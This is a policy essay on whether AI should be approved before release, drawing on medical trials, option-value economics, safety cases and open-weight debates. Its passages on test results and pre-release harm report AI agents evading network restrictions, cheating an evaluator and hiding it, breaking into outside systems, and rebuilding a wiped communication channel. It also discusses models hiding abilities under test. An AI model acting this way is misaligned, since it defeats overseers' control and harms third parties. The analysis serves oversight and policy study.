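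Officials and doctors also disagree about what information the AI needs. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to require access to the health record held by a patient's usual doctor. The memo compares the advantages of that access with the information American doctors routinely have when they renew a prescription, which seems the right comparison. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* that the board wanted the trial stopped altogether.

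Utah's design sensibly loosens supervision as cases accumulate, which the FCA's sandbox does not do. But the threshold of 250 patients doesn't measure performance. A better rule would remove the doctors only once their disagreements with the AI had fallen below a level set in advance.

### What strong evidence looks like

Some of the best evidence on AI in medicine comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports on a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In the ordinary group, two radiologists read each scan. In the other, AI marked suspicious areas and sorted the scans by risk, and usually only one radiologist read the low-risk scans.

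AI-supported screening caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% for ordinary screening, with no more false alarms. The main measure was the number of interval cancers, those diagnosed between screenings, which was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. This 12% difference could be chance, but the trial was designed to show that AI was not much worse, and it did. Interim results had already shown that AI reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%.

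The trial had to be very large because interval cancers are rare, and fewer than 200 occurred among its 106,000 women. Recruitment ran from April 2021 to December 2022, and the researchers then had to wait about two years for interval cancers to appear. When the final results came out in January 2026, the software was nearly five years old. It had been on sale in Europe since before the trial started, so the strongest evidence came long after permission to sell.

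A regulator that demanded this much evidence before release would have kept a useful tool from patients for almost five years. A general AI model becomes outdated in months, before such a trial could finish. Faster measures exist, such as the number of cancers found at screening, but doctors can't be sure that finding more cancers saves lives, because some would never have caused harm.

### Endpoints, trials and reports of harm

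The Swedish researchers knew what to count because doctors had long agreed that an interval cancer may mean that screening failed. Medicine has many such agreed endpoints, including death within five years, a second heart attack and a return to hospital. Finance has few, because a customer who loses money may have bought a bad product or made a fair bet and lost. A general AI model is harder still to evaluate because it has no single purpose to test it against.

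Financial regulators could copy medicine's randomized trials more easily than the outcome measures those trials use. A regulator with more suitable applicants than sandbox places could choose among them by lottery. After a few years, comparing customers' complaints and losses at the applicants that won places with those at the applicants that didn't would show what the sandbox had achieved.

Medicine also has compulsory reporting. In the United States, a manufacturer that learns its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury must generally tell the FDA within 30 days, and the agency publishes the reports. Researchers can therefore study failures that manufacturers might not have disclosed voluntarily. By contrast, the FCA keeps its sandbox firms' final reports confidential.

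The medical system still misses many problems with AI devices. Ren and colleagues searched the FDA's database and the safety notices of 18 European countries and found no matching report for 22 of the 43 recalled AI devices, though some reports may have used a different product name. MHRA also found that hospitals and manufacturers underuse its reporting channels, and that people often discover problems such as over-reliance on AI only after harm has occurred, if at all. The new American state laws on frontier AI require reports only of critical safety incidents, so they will produce little data on ordinary injuries.

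## Can a regulator tell before release whether a model is safe enough?

A regulator can find some dangers in a frontier model before release, mainly those that somebody has thought to look for. No test can yet show that a model is safe enough the way a large trial can for a drug. This weakens the case for a permission-first regime, because the delay burdens developers and users even when the check finds nothing.

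### What approval regulation needs

In 2024 Carpenter and Ezell asked whether frontier AI meets the conditions that make approval regulation work for drugs. The regulator needs a clearly defined product from an identifiable company, and experiments that predict harm. It must also be able to see that the company ran the experiments and to understand the results. They thought AI might not yet meet these conditions.

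Every packet of a drug contains the same molecule, but an AI model is not a fixed product. Its developer can retrain it, and a company that builds on it can connect it to new tools, and either change can make it more dangerous. A model's safeguards can also vary. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, like their predecessors, are one model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A regulator that had tested only Fable would not know how Mythos responds to a dangerous request. The regulator would also have to work quickly, because 5.2 was Anthropic's third version of the pair in five months.

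Predicting the harm is harder still. Economists speak of Knightian uncertainty when people can list the possible events but cannot put probabilities on them. Carpenter and Ezell argue that with AI, some of the events may not be on the list. Developers rely heavily on red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, but testers mostly try what they can already imagine. Bank regulators had the same problem before the 2008 financial crisis. None of their stress tests included a severe enough fall in house prices.

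A model may also behave better in a test than in use. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal tests got around network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. Engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and eventually found four incidents in which its models had gained access to real organisations' systems. An official who sees only a summary of a developer's tests is unlikely to recognise a problem that the developer itself misread for two months.

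Drug regulators have an easier job, largely because they know what to look for. Many drugs strain the liver, so companies measure liver damage in their trials, and doctors know from long experience how often it leads to a transplant or death. The trials also include enough people to detect common side effects. AI has no comparable record of catastrophes, and nobody could ethically run a trial to produce one. An AI model could also do harm even if its developer decided not to release it, because someone could steal and use it, whereas a drug that fails its trials is harmless once it is shelved.

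Even so, drug companies do not always deliver the evidence they promise. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do follow-up studies. Banks are easier to watch, partly because American agencies employ, by Carpenter and Ezell's count, more than 60,000 bank examiners. No government has nearly that many people examining AI.

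### What could still work

Carpenter and Ezell do not regard these obstacles as permanent. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that the companies renting out the computers can probably notice it. A regulator can also track developers more easily when there are a handful rather than hundreds. These conditions hold fairly well in the United States for now, but they would fail if training became much cheaper or moved to countries with weaker rules.

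The tests could improve with practice, as they did for drugs. American drug law began in 1906 by letting regulators inspect and remove products already on sale. Review before sale came only in the 1930s, after several crises and advances in pharmacology. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that regulators could similarly use lighter rules for AI, such as registration and incident reports, to learn what a later approval system should measure. They acknowledge that a severe harm might occur while regulators were still learning.

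### A laboratory trial with novices

Biology has some of the best evidence on whether tests predict danger. AI models had beaten experts on written questions about laboratory work, raising fears that they could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the models would help beginners in an actual laboratory.

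Researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 76 people to have internet access with AI tools blocked, and 77 to have internet access plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The participants worked alone, without instructions, on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

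Four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five without it (6.6%). The AI group did better in four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The difference in cell growing came closest to significance, with 69% succeeding with AI and 55% without. People with AI also tended to get further through each task, even when they did not finish it.

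This result is less reassuring than it first appears. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. So few did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. They also warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, since it covers beginners and models from mid-2025.

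A regulator that relied on the written tests in 2025 would probably have overestimated what beginners could do with AI and might have refused a safe model, while one that relied on the trial alone could have missed a real increase in danger. The trial was also too slow to inform any release decision. Two new models came out while it was running, and the results appeared six months after the last session. Such trials would be more useful if a regulator ran one every year or so to learn how scores on quick written tests translate into success in a laboratory.

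### Average scores and bad runs

Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, report how often a model answers correctly, or whether it does so at least once in several tries. Google researchers argue that these scores show what a model can do at its best but hide how badly it can fail. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times.

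If a model gets a question right in five of the six runs, its ordinary score on that question is 83%. But if someone picks four of the six runs at random, the chance that all four are right is only one in three. Kelly and colleagues multiply this chance across the four variants in a group, so a model that got five out of six on each variant would score 1/81, or just over 1%.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% on the stricter measure. Among all 18 models, the gap between solving a group at least once and solving it reliably ranged from 8 to 80 percentage points.

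These figures exaggerate how often models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some earlier model had got wrong. Human volunteers got 91% right on the original question in each group, which is below the best models' score on a single try. Misread images caused 73% of the wrong answers, so the exam is poor evidence about weapons or hacking, and its scoring method is more useful to a regulator than its results.

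A test of dangerous abilities should measure a model's best performance, because someone trying to build a weapon can ask the same question many times and keep the best answer. Safeguards should instead be judged by their worst performance, since repeated attempts make a failure more likely. If a filter stops 99% of harmful requests and each attempt is independent, a person who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. The developer might suspend the account long before then, but a test that reported only the 99% figure would not show how much safety depended on suspending accounts.

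### The judgment on Claude Mythos 5.2

In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's higher threshold for biology, which concerns help with novel chemical or biological weapons. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on Anthropic's published test results, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the decision but not entirely with how the company reached it.

In one exercise, teams worked with the model for 16 hours on difficult scientific problems, and graders scored their reports. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model misjudged which details mattered and how new its ideas were. But graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in 16 hours without it.

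The participants' opinions may be unreliable. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, people who used AI became less convinced over the weeks that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. The low feasibility scores are better evidence for Anthropic's decision, though they depend on the graders' judgment.

Mowshowitz complains that nobody outside the company knows what result would have crossed the threshold. Each new model does moderately better than the last, and the company decides whether the accumulated improvement is too much. Mowshowitz expects that someone will find a way around the models' remaining weaknesses, and doubts that this method would reveal the resulting jump in advance. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, 5.1, made a similar judgment, with some uncertainty.

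Mowshowitz also rejects a separate decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed a threshold for autonomy. He cites an estimate by the independent evaluator METR that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. Two readers of much the same evidence can therefore disagree about whether a model has passed. A company running a drug trial normally has to name its main outcome measure before the results come in, which leaves less room for such disagreement. Anthropic sets and revises its own thresholds, and in August it updated the one for novel weapons in its *Risk Report* (2026). It may have had good reasons, but a regulator could not let an applicant change the threshold used to judge it.

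### Who would do the checking

In the United States the most likely examiner is CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is tiny, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) adds that its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Developers and the public could reasonably wonder whether such an examiner would be harsher on companies that had quarrelled with the administration and more lenient with those on good terms with it.

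Money would solve only some of this. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) estimates that a House draft bill implied about $100 million a year for the centre. Running tests takes relatively little computing power, so the harder problem is paying experts who could earn far more at a developer. Most people with the right skills have worked at a developer, and some will want to go back, so the centre would need rules on conflicts of interest. Its staff would also need security clearances and a way to get classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks from other government agencies.

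Under OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint, which Khan's paper examines, the centre would test the most capable models before release but could not block them. If it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so the check would be weakest when the centre was busiest. Khan suggests giving the centre a limited extension instead. This seems sensible, though a developer would want a firm limit on the number of extensions.

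Britain's AI Security Institute also tests frontier models, and Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 includes a section on its findings. The institute must rely largely on what developers agree to show it. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that outsiders can warn most AI companies or publish what they find, but cannot stop anything. In September 2026 Amodei promised outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, and Altman committed OpenAI to the same. Such access would let evaluators see how a developer ran its tests as well as the results, but it would still depend on a promise the company could withdraw.

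Private assessors could add staff quickly, but the developer usually chooses and pays them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) says that safety claims about AI still rely entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they select. That is an overstatement, given the government tests, but the conflict of interest is real. The paper proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit and fund assessors, making them less dependent on developers.

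Developers will probably influence the tests, whoever does the checking. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would develop its methods with them. Khan accepts that the centre needs their expertise, but wants it to publish its methods, have outsiders validate them and keep the final say. The centre already works with private firms. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that it supported Scale's new test of chemical risk. Scale sells data to AI developers, and one of them, Meta, bought 49% of it in 2025. Someone without such ties should check the test, though the ties do not make it a bad one.

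### Safety cases instead of pass marks

China's pass marks for chatbots suit a regulator that can list the forbidden questions in advance. For dangers that are hard to list in advance, a regulator could ask the developer for a safety case, a structured argument that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer breaks the argument into claims and gives evidence for each, and the regulator looks for flaws. Operators of British offshore oil platforms have had to write safety cases since the 1990s, following the 1988 Piper Alpha fire, which killed 167 people.

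A developer might claim, for example, that releasing its model would not help a beginner make a known virus. It could argue that the model gives beginners little help in the laboratory, and that its filters would stop most dangerous requests anyway. A trial like the one by Hong and colleagues would be evidence for the first claim, and attacks by outside testers would be evidence for the second. Because the regulator would see these claims and not just a single test score, it could ask what happens if a user is not a beginner, or if someone steals the model and removes the filters.

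Anthropic's *Risk Report* is structured in much this way. It makes eight numbered claims about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. One claim is that a model is very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects its behaviour generally. Anthropic supports this with four lines of evidence, including experience with earlier models and tests of the current ones. According to the report, no line of evidence on its own supports a conclusion stronger than "unlikely", and two support only "somewhat unlikely". The report also lists limitations, such as the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

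Several pieces of moderate evidence can together support a strong conclusion, but only if they would not all fail for the same reason. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a developer's tests have missed a dangerous ability and a 10% chance that its monitoring would miss the misuse. If these failures are independent, the chance of both is 1%. If the model can detect when it is being observed and hides the ability, the chance of both could be close to 10%. Finding such common causes is probably the most valuable thing an outside reviewer can do.

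One weakness of safety cases is that the developer writes the argument and has every reason to find it convincing. After a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, an official inquiry found that its safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger. The people who wrote it had largely assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. A regulator without the staff to challenge a safety case would be better off with a crude pass mark, which takes little skill to apply.

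### What an imperfect check can still do

Supporters of approval reply that an imperfect check can still be worth having. In a hypothetical group of 200 models, 10 are dangerous, and a test catches six of those but also flags one in ten of the safe models.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Safe models | 19 | 171 | 190 |
| Total | 25 | 175 | 200 |

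Without the test, 5% of released models would be dangerous. If the regulator approves only those that pass, the figure drops to 2.3%. But 19 of the 25 flagged models are safe, so a regulator that refused them all would refuse about three safe models for every dangerous one. It would do better to treat a flag as a reason for closer testing.

The table overstates the test's value in one respect, because it treats all dangerous models as equally easy to catch. A test will most easily catch a model that openly explains how to make a known poison. It is more likely to miss one with an unfamiliar ability, or one that behaves well only while someone is testing it. For instance, weeks of testing did not reveal the weakness in Fable 5 that Amazon's researchers later found. A regulator that presented every pass as proof of safety could make users less careful.

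Requiring approval can also produce evidence that would not otherwise exist. Carpenter and Ezell argue that companies test more when they need a regulator's approval, because the regulator usually demands more proof than a company would want for itself. Drug companies also have a reason to stay on good terms with the regulator, because they make most of their profit on new products that still need approval. This reason should be even stronger for AI developers, who need to release a new model every few months.

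The extra testing is useful only if developers cannot train their models to pass. To prevent this, the regulator could keep some of the questions secret. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology plans to grade models in selected areas on data that only it provides. The regulator could also require each developer to predict, before release, which kinds of misuse will occur and how often. After a few years it could compare those predictions with the reported incidents and drop the tests that had predicted nothing.

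## Which regime deals better with harms that are hard to reverse?

Even a mediocre test before release may be worth waiting for if nobody can undo a mistake. If the developer can withdraw a dangerous model within hours, waiting for the same test may do more harm than good. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out how much it is worth to keep a choice open when a decision can't be reversed, using the example of a natural area that somebody wanted to build on.

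### Option value

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the model in its simplest form. A landowner can build now, or preserve the land and decide again later. Building is permanent, but an owner who waits learns, before deciding again, whether the land is worth more built on or wild.

An owner who ignored this future knowledge would compare the average value of building later with the average value of preserving the land, and plan for the higher one. An owner who takes it into account can expect to pick whichever option turns out better. If *B* is the later value of building and *P* the later value of preserving, the gain, called the option value, is E[max(*B*, *P*)] − max(E[*B*], E[*P*]), where E means the average over all possible outcomes. The option value is never negative, and it does not depend on the owner disliking risk.

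According to an OECD chapter on cost-benefit analysis, the argument for waiting applies only when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more. People who want to delay AI sometimes forget the opportunity to learn. Fisher notes that an owner who learned nothing by waiting would not benefit from postponing the decision.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI model brings benefits of 10 in each of two periods. It has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous model also does harm of 40 in each period it is available. The expected harm is therefore 8 per period, so releasing the model has an expected value of 2 in the first period.

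If the developer can recall the model, and the first period would reveal any danger, the second period is worth 10 when the model is safe and nothing when it isn't, which averages 8. Adding the 2 from the first period makes releasing now worth 10 in total. Waiting for a perfect test gives up that 2 and is worth 8.

If nobody can recall the model, a dangerous one stays in use and causes a net loss of 30 in the second period. The chance of this is 20%, so it lowers the expected value of releasing now by 6, to 4, while waiting is still worth 8.

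| | Release now | Wait for a perfect test |
|---|---|---|
| The developer can recall the model | 10 | 8 |
| Nobody can recall the model | 4 | 8 |

A regulator who waited without learning anything would release the model in the second period and gain 2, which is less than the gain from releasing it at once. The perfect test raises the value of waiting from 2 to 8. The option value is therefore 6, which is enough to make waiting the better choice when recall is impossible.

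Real tests are imperfect. Suppose the test finds a dangerous model with probability *d* and never flags a safe one. Waiting is then worth 2 + 6*d*, which is more than the 4 from an irreversible release only if *d* is greater than one third. False alarms raise this threshold a little. If a test caught 60% of dangerous models but also led the regulator to refuse 10% of safe ones, waiting would be worth 4.8, still slightly better than an irreversible release.

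Recalls are imperfect too, because somebody has to notice the danger. If *r* is the chance that someone notices and gets the model recalled after the first period, releasing now is worth 4 + 6*r*. Waiting is better only if *d* exceeds *r* by more than one third, because waiting gives up the first period's benefits. If monitoring after release catches more than two thirds of dangerous models in time, even a perfect test isn't worth the wait.

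The numbers are invented, but the comparison is useful for real models. A permission-first regime does better when tests find dangers much more reliably than a recall could end them, while a permissionless one does better when problems show up quickly in use and the developer can switch the model off.

The size of the harm also matters. If a dangerous model did harm of 400 per period, releasing models untested would be expected to do more harm than good, even with a reliable recall. If recall were impossible, a test would have to catch about 90% of dangerous models before releasing the models that passed was better than releasing none. If the harm were 4,000 per period, the test would have to catch about 99%. The possibility of catastrophe therefore strengthens the case for requiring permission, but it also makes passing a weak test a poor reason to grant it.

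### Slow adoption or learning by use

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman apply similar reasoning to a model economy in which every industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, after which some industries will be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely. The best plan in this model is to adopt the new technology first in the industries where the damage would be smallest and add others as confidence grows, slowly at first and faster later.

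In their illustration, the technology has a 20% chance of being disastrous. The disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the industries using the technology would be unable to stop using it. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%. Faster growth calls for slower adoption because a more capable technology does more damage. Faster growth also puts more of the benefits in the distant future, so a short delay hardly reduces them.

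The model's timescale of decades comes largely from its assumption that a disaster typically takes 20 years to arrive. Under the paper's formula, the estimated chance of disaster falls from 20% to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster, and to 3% after 40. If disasters typically arrived within one year, the estimate would fall to 3% after only two years. The model is therefore a good argument for gradual adoption, but it gives only weak support for any particular timetable.

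Acemoglu and Lensman also find that companies adopt too fast when they bear only part of the damage. Their remedy, which they call a sandbox, lets low-risk industries adopt freely but makes high-risk ones wait. Unlike the FCA's sandbox, it sorts industries by possible harm and has no supervised trial.

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, replied to an early version of their paper with *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), which models a society that learns about AI's harms by using it. If a harmful technology reaches 30% of its possible users in the first period, there is a 30% chance that the harm becomes visible. If nobody uses it, society learns nothing by waiting. Rapid adoption therefore has the added benefit of revealing problems sooner.

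Acemoglu and Lensman differ from Gans in their assumptions about where the evidence comes from. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that it arrives with time, at the same rate however many industries use the technology. They defend this as a simplification, since people can recognise many possible misuses before a technology is widespread. Gans calls this kind of learning "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing. His table, simplified here, compares early adoption with what a regulator would choose if nobody could learn anything.

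| | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Society learns through use | Adopt faster | Slower if benefits seem larger than harms, perhaps faster if they seem smaller |
| Society learns through time alone | No change | Slower if benefits seem larger than harms, no change if they seem smaller |

Advocates of permission-first and permissionless regimes disagree less about irreversible technologies than they appear to in the debate. Both recommend holding back at first if a technology looks good on balance but can't be withdrawn once it is deployed.

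The worked example can be analysed with Gans's model. With a reliable recall, releasing the AI model is worthwhile up to a 40% chance that it is dangerous, although above 25% the first period alone makes a loss on average. Without a recall, the best choice would be to release it to about two thirds of users first, which is worth about 4.7, compared with 4 for a full release. With that option available, a test before release would have to catch about 44% of dangerous models to be worth waiting for, instead of a third.

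Each assumption fits some AI harms. Doctors' over-reliance on an AI tool appeared only in real hospitals, and Amazon's researchers found the weakness in Fable 5 after its release. Both cases fit Gans's assumption. But researchers can test whether a model helps a beginner in a biology laboratory without releasing it.

Learning by use is least attractive when the first clear evidence would be the disaster itself. It is also slow when disasters are rare. If a dangerous model would cause a disaster every ten years on average, a year without one lowers the estimated chance that the model is dangerous only from 20% to about 18%. Acemoglu and Lensman accept in their conclusion that early adoption might teach society about misuse, but note that it might also raise the risk. They suggest studying experiments in a few industries.

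*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that can expand a technology but never shrink it, and that may know more than the regulator about the danger. In this model, a cap on how much the technology can grow in each period gives the best guarantee against the worst case. The regulator adjusts the cap as evidence arrives. A company that has learned something worrying can still go more slowly than the cap allows, which benefits everyone.

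A cap like this could work for a hosted model by limiting the number of users or the tasks the model performs. It would be hard to apply to published weights, because anyone with a suitable computer can use them as soon as they are released. The theoretical model also includes only one company, so it leaves out pressure from rivals.

### What a recall can undo

Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that every loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs only one way. Treating reversibility as a matter of degree is more practical. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* suggests asking whether an effect would fade by itself and whether people could reverse it if they tried. AI harms differ widely in both respects.

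| Harm | What a recall stops | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A hosted model misleads users or helps attackers | Nearly all further use, within hours | Damage already done |
| People misuse an open-weight model | Downloads from the developer | Every existing copy |
| Someone publishes a weakness in a security system | The model's help in finding more | The knowledge |
| Attackers steal data with a model's help | Further thefts using that model | The stolen copies |
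| People die | Further deaths that depend on the model | The deaths |
| A developer loses control of a model | Copies the developer can still reach | Copies elsewhere |

The target of an attack can sometimes repair damage that recalling the AI system would not. A bank can replace a stolen card number within days, but a hospital can't make a patient's stolen medical records private again. Software companies can fix a published flaw, though attackers have time to use it before everyone installs the update.

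Cryptography, which protects messages and payments, is harder to repair than ordinary software because so many systems rely on the same methods. In November 2026 Anthropic published an attack on some of the mathematics behind newer methods. A panel of experts, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, found that the attack did not break the American standards but expected it to improve. Now that the attack is public, nobody can withdraw it. By contrast, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement in December that they had restricted access to other weaknesses they had found and reported to the government. Keeping a weakness secret preserves the choice to publish it later, after people have switched to safer methods. Switching cannot protect messages that an attacker has already copied and may later be able to read.

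These findings also show a limit of requiring approval before release. Developers found the weaknesses using their own models, so the dangerous knowledge existed whether or not they released the models. A government worried about this kind of harm needs rules on how developers handle discoveries as well as on what they release.

Deaths are permanent, but which regime is better still depends largely on how many would happen before a recall took effect. If a faulty health chatbot caused a death every few months, withdrawing it after the second would prevent most of the deaths it might have caused. If a model helped someone release a contagious virus, withdrawing the model would prevent almost none of the deaths, because the virus would spread without it.

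Society can also make some harms easier to reverse. In a commentary for Project Syndicate, Gans (2024) called for institutions and infrastructure that make it possible to back out of AI adoption. A hospital that keeps staff who can write discharge summaries themselves can stop using an AI tool the same day. If those skills are lost, the hospital will find it hard to stop using the tool, even if the tool is a hosted service that can be switched off instantly.

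### Open-weight models

Open weights are the clearest case for a check before release, because the chance of recalling them effectively is close to zero. With the worked example's numbers, a test that catches more than a third of dangerous models is therefore worth waiting for.

*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen more AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency blamed easily available hacking software, much of it from legitimate security testing, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to hosted models.

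The report is only limited evidence against open weights. The agency did not say how many attackers used open models and how many bought access to hosted ones. It also said that AI had made familiar attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that the attacks exploited no new kinds of weakness and organisations could still protect themselves with basic security measures. But if attackers move from a hosted model to an open one, no provider can cut off their access by closing their accounts.

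Withholding weights also delays defenders, and it may delay them more than attackers. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) models this possibility. A state agency or a rich criminal group can steal weights, buy access through intermediaries or use a foreign model, but a small hospital's security team usually can't. In Commey's illustrative figures, sophisticated attackers find an adequate substitute after about 1.05 years on average, and ordinary defenders after about 1.43. A year after a developer decides to withhold a model, 61% of those attackers and 50% of the defenders would have a substitute. Publishing the model at the start would therefore have given access to a larger additional share of defenders than of attackers.

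Casual attackers have few ways to get a capable model unless it is published, so publishing one gives them nearly the full benefit of having it. Default safeguards may still discourage some of them, even though experts can remove the safeguards.

Developers could also give a model to selected defenders before publishing it. For this to work, the defenders must put their protections in place before publication and before attackers find a substitute. In one of Commey's examples, defenders take two years on average to do this and attackers take three months to find a substitute, so a one-year head start succeeds only 11% of the time. With his more favourable baseline figures, in which defenders need about five months, the same formula gives 70% for a one-year head start but only 18% for 30 days. A short preview may therefore do little unless the defenders can act very quickly.

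Commey compares four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards come out best in 43.6% of them, a head start for defenders in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and nearly unrestricted weights in 6.8%. These shares are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the ranges he chose for the assumptions. With wider ranges, controlled access comes out best in 32.3% of combinations. It does best when misuse would be severe and attackers would be slow to find a substitute.

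Commey's model doesn't allow the developer to learn that its AI model is more dangerous than it seemed, so it leaves out option value, a major reason to withhold weights. A developer can publish private weights later but cannot take them back once they are published. Commey subtracts a penalty for irreversible losses from the value of open release, but assumes its size. For an AI model that might help somebody start an epidemic, that assumed penalty could outweigh everything else.

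A developer who hosts a model for a while before publishing its weights can learn from its use and still decide to withhold them. In the worked example, this would be worth 10 if hosted use revealed every danger, compared with 4 for publishing at once and 8 for waiting for a perfect test. In practice it would reveal less, because users of a hosted model face safeguards and monitoring that attackers could escape once they had the weights. Hosting first would also delay some benefits of open weights, such as keeping private data on one's own computer.

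### Harm before public release

A check at public release comes too late to prevent harm during a developer's own tests. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing, with no human directing the individual steps. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that the agents also compromised some of OpenAI's own systems and communicated between test runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate.

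The agents' activity was also hard to stop. OpenAI rebuilt the service they had been using and wiped their message board, but the agents built a new board within days of the tests restarting. A scientific panel set up by the United Nations warned that stopping this incident gave no assurance that people could control more capable systems. If people lost control of a model, even its developer might be unable to recall it.

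A permission-first regime might increase this danger, because it would require more tests of skills such as hacking. The tests therefore need rules, such as requiring strong isolation and a person with the power to stop them. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that control over an irreversible decision is meaningful only if someone can intervene before its consequences become permanent. For some models, the consequences may become permanent during training or testing, long before the developer thinks about a launch.

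Liability can apply to harm at any stage of a model's development or use, as California's lawsuit over the break-in shows, but only after the harm has happened. Licence requirements for training or internal use would apply before any harm occurred. Even the SAFE AI Act's tests before internal deployment would not be enough if a model could do damage during the test.

A dangerous model also poses some risk while people study it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines whether developers should pause for safety research early or wait until stronger models can help with it. If they wait, they go through the intervening period without the extra protection from early research, and the pause itself may be more dangerous. Pausing early is better unless stronger models would make the research more productive and the lessons of an early pause would have become outdated.

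### When waiting does the lasting harm

Delaying a model can also lead to deaths. If a model would have helped doctors find a treatment a year sooner, approving the model later does not bring back the patients who died in that year. Delay can do lasting harm in computer security too. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, quotes Richard Horne, who runs Britain's cyber security agency, as saying that AI helps people find and fix flaws "faster than ever". The team behind Linux, which runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month. If thieves copy a hospital's records through a flaw that an unreleased model would have found, releasing the model afterwards won't make the records private again.

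The worked example already counts the benefits that users lose during the first period. Suppose that waiting also does lasting harm of *c*. Waiting for a perfect test is then worth 8 − *c*, which beats an irreversible release only if *c* is less than 4. If *c* is 2, an imperfect test has to catch more than two thirds of dangerous models for waiting to be better, compared with one third if *c* is 0. An official who counts only the irreversible harms of release will therefore delay too often.

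A government can end a mistaken delay as soon as it has better evidence, but nobody can stop published weights from circulating. Ending the delay prevents further losses, though the earlier ones are permanent. The exception is when the opportunity disappears during the delay, as when a model that could help contain an outbreak in its first week may be nearly useless by the tenth.

Limited access, as in Project Glasswing, can reduce the harm of waiting without giving up the power to recall the model. It works best when the people who most need the model are few and easy to identify, and would do less for thousands of small hospitals.

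Regulation can be hard to reverse as well. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, observes that environmental rules impose unrecoverable costs, while early action prevents irreversible damage. Uncertainty about the danger can therefore be a reason to postpone a costly rule as well as the activity it would restrict.

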